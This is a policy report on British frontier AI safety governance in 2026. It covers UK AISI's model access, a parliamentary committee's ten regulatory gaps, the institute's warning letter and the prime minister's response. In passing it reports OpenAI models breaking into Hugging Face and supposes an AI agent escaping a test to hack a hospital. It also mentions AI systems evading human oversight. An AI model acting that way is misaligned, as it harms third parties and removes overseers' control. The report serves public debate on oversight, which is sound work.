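The American concern was reasonable. A model that is very good at finding security flaws is dangerous in the wrong hands, and each extra group of testers raises the risk of theft. But testing second leaves the British with less time. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and plans to release it on 15 April. If American testers take 30 days, the maximum under Trump's June order, British testers get 15. That is enough for UK AISI's standard tests, but not for the several weeks it wants when a model shows a large jump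 in ability. If the developer plans to release the model after 30 days, British testers get no time before release.

Regaining access did not guarantee UK AISI enough time to test models. Its test of GPT-6.2 Astra in November, a month after it regained access, lasted four days.

Relying on consent did make the dispute easier to settle. The two governments and the developers resolved it in weeks, whereas a legal battle between Britain and an American company could have outlasted the model's time at the frontier. But Britain had no formal way to object, and it has no assurance that the White House will not make the same request about the next model.

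### The measures of 12 October

The day after the *Telegraph*'s report, ministers announced a set of protections against AI risks. Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) gives the main ones:

- The government would use frontier AI more widely to defend its own computer systems. Two pilots had already helped to find and fix more than a thousand possible weaknesses.
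- It would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and to the wider rules, to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI risks. These include AI systems that evade human oversight.
- The NCSC and UK AISI would work out how to respond to a serious incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for.
- Officials would look at how to identify and report near misses.
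- The government would support AI verification, which means checking developers' claims about how they built and tested their systems. It promised details in the coming months.

The first measure expanded something that already worked. The others were mostly promises to study a problem, and none of them gave UK AISI a new power. Narayan, the AI minister, gave developers good advice but had no way to enforce it: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

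Later that month, the government proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passed such a clause, Britain could stop relying entirely on voluntary access. But the power might go to a minister or a regulator instead of UK AISI, and Burnham's office did not mention the power when it described the bill on 30 November.

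### Pressure from Parliament

Several groups in Parliament had been pressing ministers since early September. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about the OpenAI models that had broken into Hugging Face. In the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what reporting rules applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

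On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee found the law "patchy and confused", with many regulators and nobody coordinating them. It also complained that powerful developers could pass legal liability to the businesses that use their models, even though those businesses are often less able to spot a fault.

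More than 70 MPs and peers went further and asked Burnham to support the MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

The Commons business committee opened its own inquiry on 13 October. It first heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees about the safety concerns that had led them to leave. It then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, followed by UK AISI and senior officials (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The committee's 11 members are Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs, and its chair, Liam Byrne, is Labour.

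### The committee's ten gaps

The inquiry's first report came out on 18 November. Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises UK AISI's work as "invaluable" but concludes that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It identifies these gaps:

1. Britain has not defined which harms are acceptable or set thresholds for risk.
2. The state has no statutory power to get access to models.
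3. Nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims.
4. Controls on training, containment and the use of models inside a company before release are too weak.
5. Developers do not have to provide evidence of safety before release.
6. They do not have to report incidents.
7. The state has no power to restrict or halt the deployment of a model.
8. There are too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as the publication of a model's weights.
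9. People harmed by AI have inadequate ways to hold somebody liable and get redress.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The committee makes recommendations on every gap and thinks Britain may need five approaches together: targeted laws against known risks, a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. British employers already have a similar legal duty to protect their workers as far as is reasonably practicable. A general duty can keep up with new technology because it does not list every danger. But developers would need to know how much risk is acceptable, so the duty depends on filling the first gap.

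The committee also makes an economic case, citing estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. It argues that this growth depends on people trusting the technology. But the figure is the top of a wide range, and it is an estimate of the benefit of AI rather than the benefit of regulating it.

### Access, verification, incidents and the power to stop

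The committee points out that, under voluntary cooperation, a developer can withhold a new model from government testers until its release, fail to report an incident, or proceed when the testers judge a model less safe than the company does. Its proposals on access, reporting and halting a model address these problems.

On **access**, the remedy is a statutory power to examine models. To be useful, the law would have to specify when the right begins, which version of a model the developer must provide and how long testers can keep it. Otherwise, a company could comply by giving testers the public version, with safeguards on, the day before release. Developers have often voluntarily supplied versions without safeguards, so a badly written law could secure less access than UK AISI already gets.

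**Independent verification** means that an outsider checks a developer's claims, for example that it fixed a flaw and repeated the test, or that no agent left its test environment. This requires the company's records as well as its model. Byrne raised an example on 30 November, when he said that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an evaluator's publication about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. There may have been good security reasons for the redactions, but readers could not judge that.

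The committee thinks Britain could sell such checking services abroad. The services would also help UK AISI, because its staff could focus on dangerous capabilities while firms checked developers' routine claims. Those firms would still need some independence from the developers paying them.

Mandatory **incident reporting** by AI developers would be the simplest of these reforms. Under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, organisations that provide essential services would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If an AI agent escaped a test in California and broke into a British hospital's computers, the hospital could report what had happened to them, but the developer would have the records showing which model was responsible, what it had been told to do and which other organisations it had reached. Requiring developers to report incidents would give the government that information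 too.

The European code of practice already sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, and Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents. Companies would have little extra work if Britain asked for similar information in a similar format.

The power to **restrict or halt** a model is the most difficult to design, because somebody must decide how much evidence is enough, how quickly officials can act and how a company can appeal. A British order could stop a developer from selling a model in Britain, but it could not stop a criminal elsewhere from using the model to attack a British hospital. It could even do harm by keeping the model from the hospital's security staff. The power makes more sense against dangers to a model's users, such as advice that encourages self-harm, because keeping the model out of Britain would protect people there.

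### The institute's letter

On 29 November UK AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about the growing risks. The government published their letter the next day (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

Burnham read two passages to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. In the first passage, the directors said that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were highly uncertain how far it would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without any human involvement, which is called recursive self-improvement.

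In the second passage, they concluded that AI might outpace people's "ability to oversee and control" it if development continued as it was, though they again said they were highly uncertain. The letter also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

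Burnham was less cautious than the directors. He told MPs that recursive self-improvement seemed to have come "a lot closer in recent months", and his office quoted him as saying the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". He may have had other grounds for this from his conversations with the heads of AI companies. These executives see unreleased models, so their statements are useful evidence, but they also have an interest in how powerful their technology appears.

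He was more concrete about hacking, saying that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. Experts had still been waiting for such a rise at the start of that month. The figure suggests that it had begun, though some of the increase may have come from victims becoming better at recognising AI or more willing to report it. Burnham also thought AI tools had probably helped with a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, but investigators were still looking into the cause.

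UK AISI had no legal power over anyone when it wrote this letter, but it could get the prime minister's attention within a day because he trusted its expertise. Burnham called the institute "a global asset" and credited Rishi Sunak with creating it.

### Burnham's response

Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. The committee could help settle disagreements between departments. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) had reported in October that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

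*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also mentions £500 million of new money for testing frontier AI, building AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last spending review. The £500 million was in the Budget, which came before the letter, so it was not a response to the warning. Burnham's office did not say how much would go to UK AISI. The institute's yearly budget is about eight times CAISSI's $10 million, so even a tenth of the £500 million would fund it for roughly a year.

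Burnham's largest plan is international. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. He wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" built on four principles:

- People can control AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
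- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

UK AISI was to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, where Britain would take over the presidency. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to developers and other countries. The institute had just over 100 technical staff and, without more people, would struggle to write standards, help foreign governments and run longer tests of each new model.

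Byrne told Burnham that his principles echoed many of the committee's. The two sets overlap on incident reporting and independent checks. Burnham suggested that the experts might even work inside the companies, which would give them a much better view but could make them dependent on the people they were checking. Burnham's principles do not include a statutory right of access or a government power to stop a release. "Step in" seems to mean that people can intervene when an AI system goes wrong, not that a government can overrule the company that owns it.

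The legal force of the compact is also undecided. The committee wants an international convention, which would normally bind the countries that ratify it, and has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure one. A compact might be only a statement of intent, like the Bletchley Declaration. It could still be useful if the countries agreed who would check developers and what information they would share.

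### Would a law give Britain what it wants?

A legal right of access might not have helped Britain in the September dispute, though the dispute is an obvious argument for one. Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. If Britain had required developers to submit models before selling them to British customers, Anthropic could have obeyed without submitting this one. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, did not get Mythos 5.1 either, even though the European Commission had been able since August to demand access to models on the EU market.

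Smith describes the October clause as covering companies anywhere in the world. Such a law would close that gap on paper, but Britain would still have to enforce it against firms whose offices, computers and executives are mostly in the United States. It could fine their British businesses or restrict their sales, but the British market is smaller than the European one, and an order from the US government would probably still prevail.

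A law would be more useful when the company itself is reluctant. A developer in a hurry could no longer avoid submitting its model to UK AISI, so more cooperative competitors would not fall behind by submitting theirs. A statutory duty would also give a company a reason to resist an informal American request, because it could say that British law required it to submit its models.

Independence is another good reason for a law, because testers who need a developer's goodwill to test its next model may be reluctant to publish embarrassing findings about the current one. There is no evidence that UK AISI has held back like this. Ties between government and industry also make independence look less secure. Matt Clifford, who helped set up the 2023 taskforce, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 while planning to remain chair of the public research agency ARIA. Onwurah called this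 "a clear conflict of interest" and asked Narayan how the government would manage it.

On the other hand, a developer that must admit testers may give them only what the law requires, and a law could hardly list every kind of help that made OpenAI's work with UK AISI in 2025 productive. This argument for relying on goodwill is weaker for incident reporting, because a company that breaks into somebody else's computers should not be able to choose whether the authorities hear about it.

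Giving UK AISI the power to stop a release could also turn a good research team into a poor regulator. Its staff would spend more time on legal procedure, and companies would send lawyers to meetings that engineers now attend. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as already "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. But Parliament could give UK AISI a right to examine models and leave penalties and any decision to halt a release to a separate regulator. UK AISI's role would then resemble that of Britain's air accident investigators, who can demand evidence from an airline but cannot fine it. Developers would still know that a bad finding might reach the regulator, so they would probably be less open than they are now.

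Ministers have moved towards legislation without committing to a full system of regulation. According to SCL, the Labour government's reply to the Commons science committee's 2024 report agreed that Britain needed AI-specific legislation and promised to consult soon on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. By April 2026, however, Narayan was telling Parliament that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated where people use them. In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Three weeks later he promised to legislate "wherever necessary".

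Those positions are compatible, since a government can regulate a hospital chatbot at the point of use and still want special rules for the frontier model it runs on. But it is unclear from them whether ministers now consider such rules necessary. The government normally has two months to answer a select committee, so its formal reply to *Guardrails for growth* is due in January 2027.
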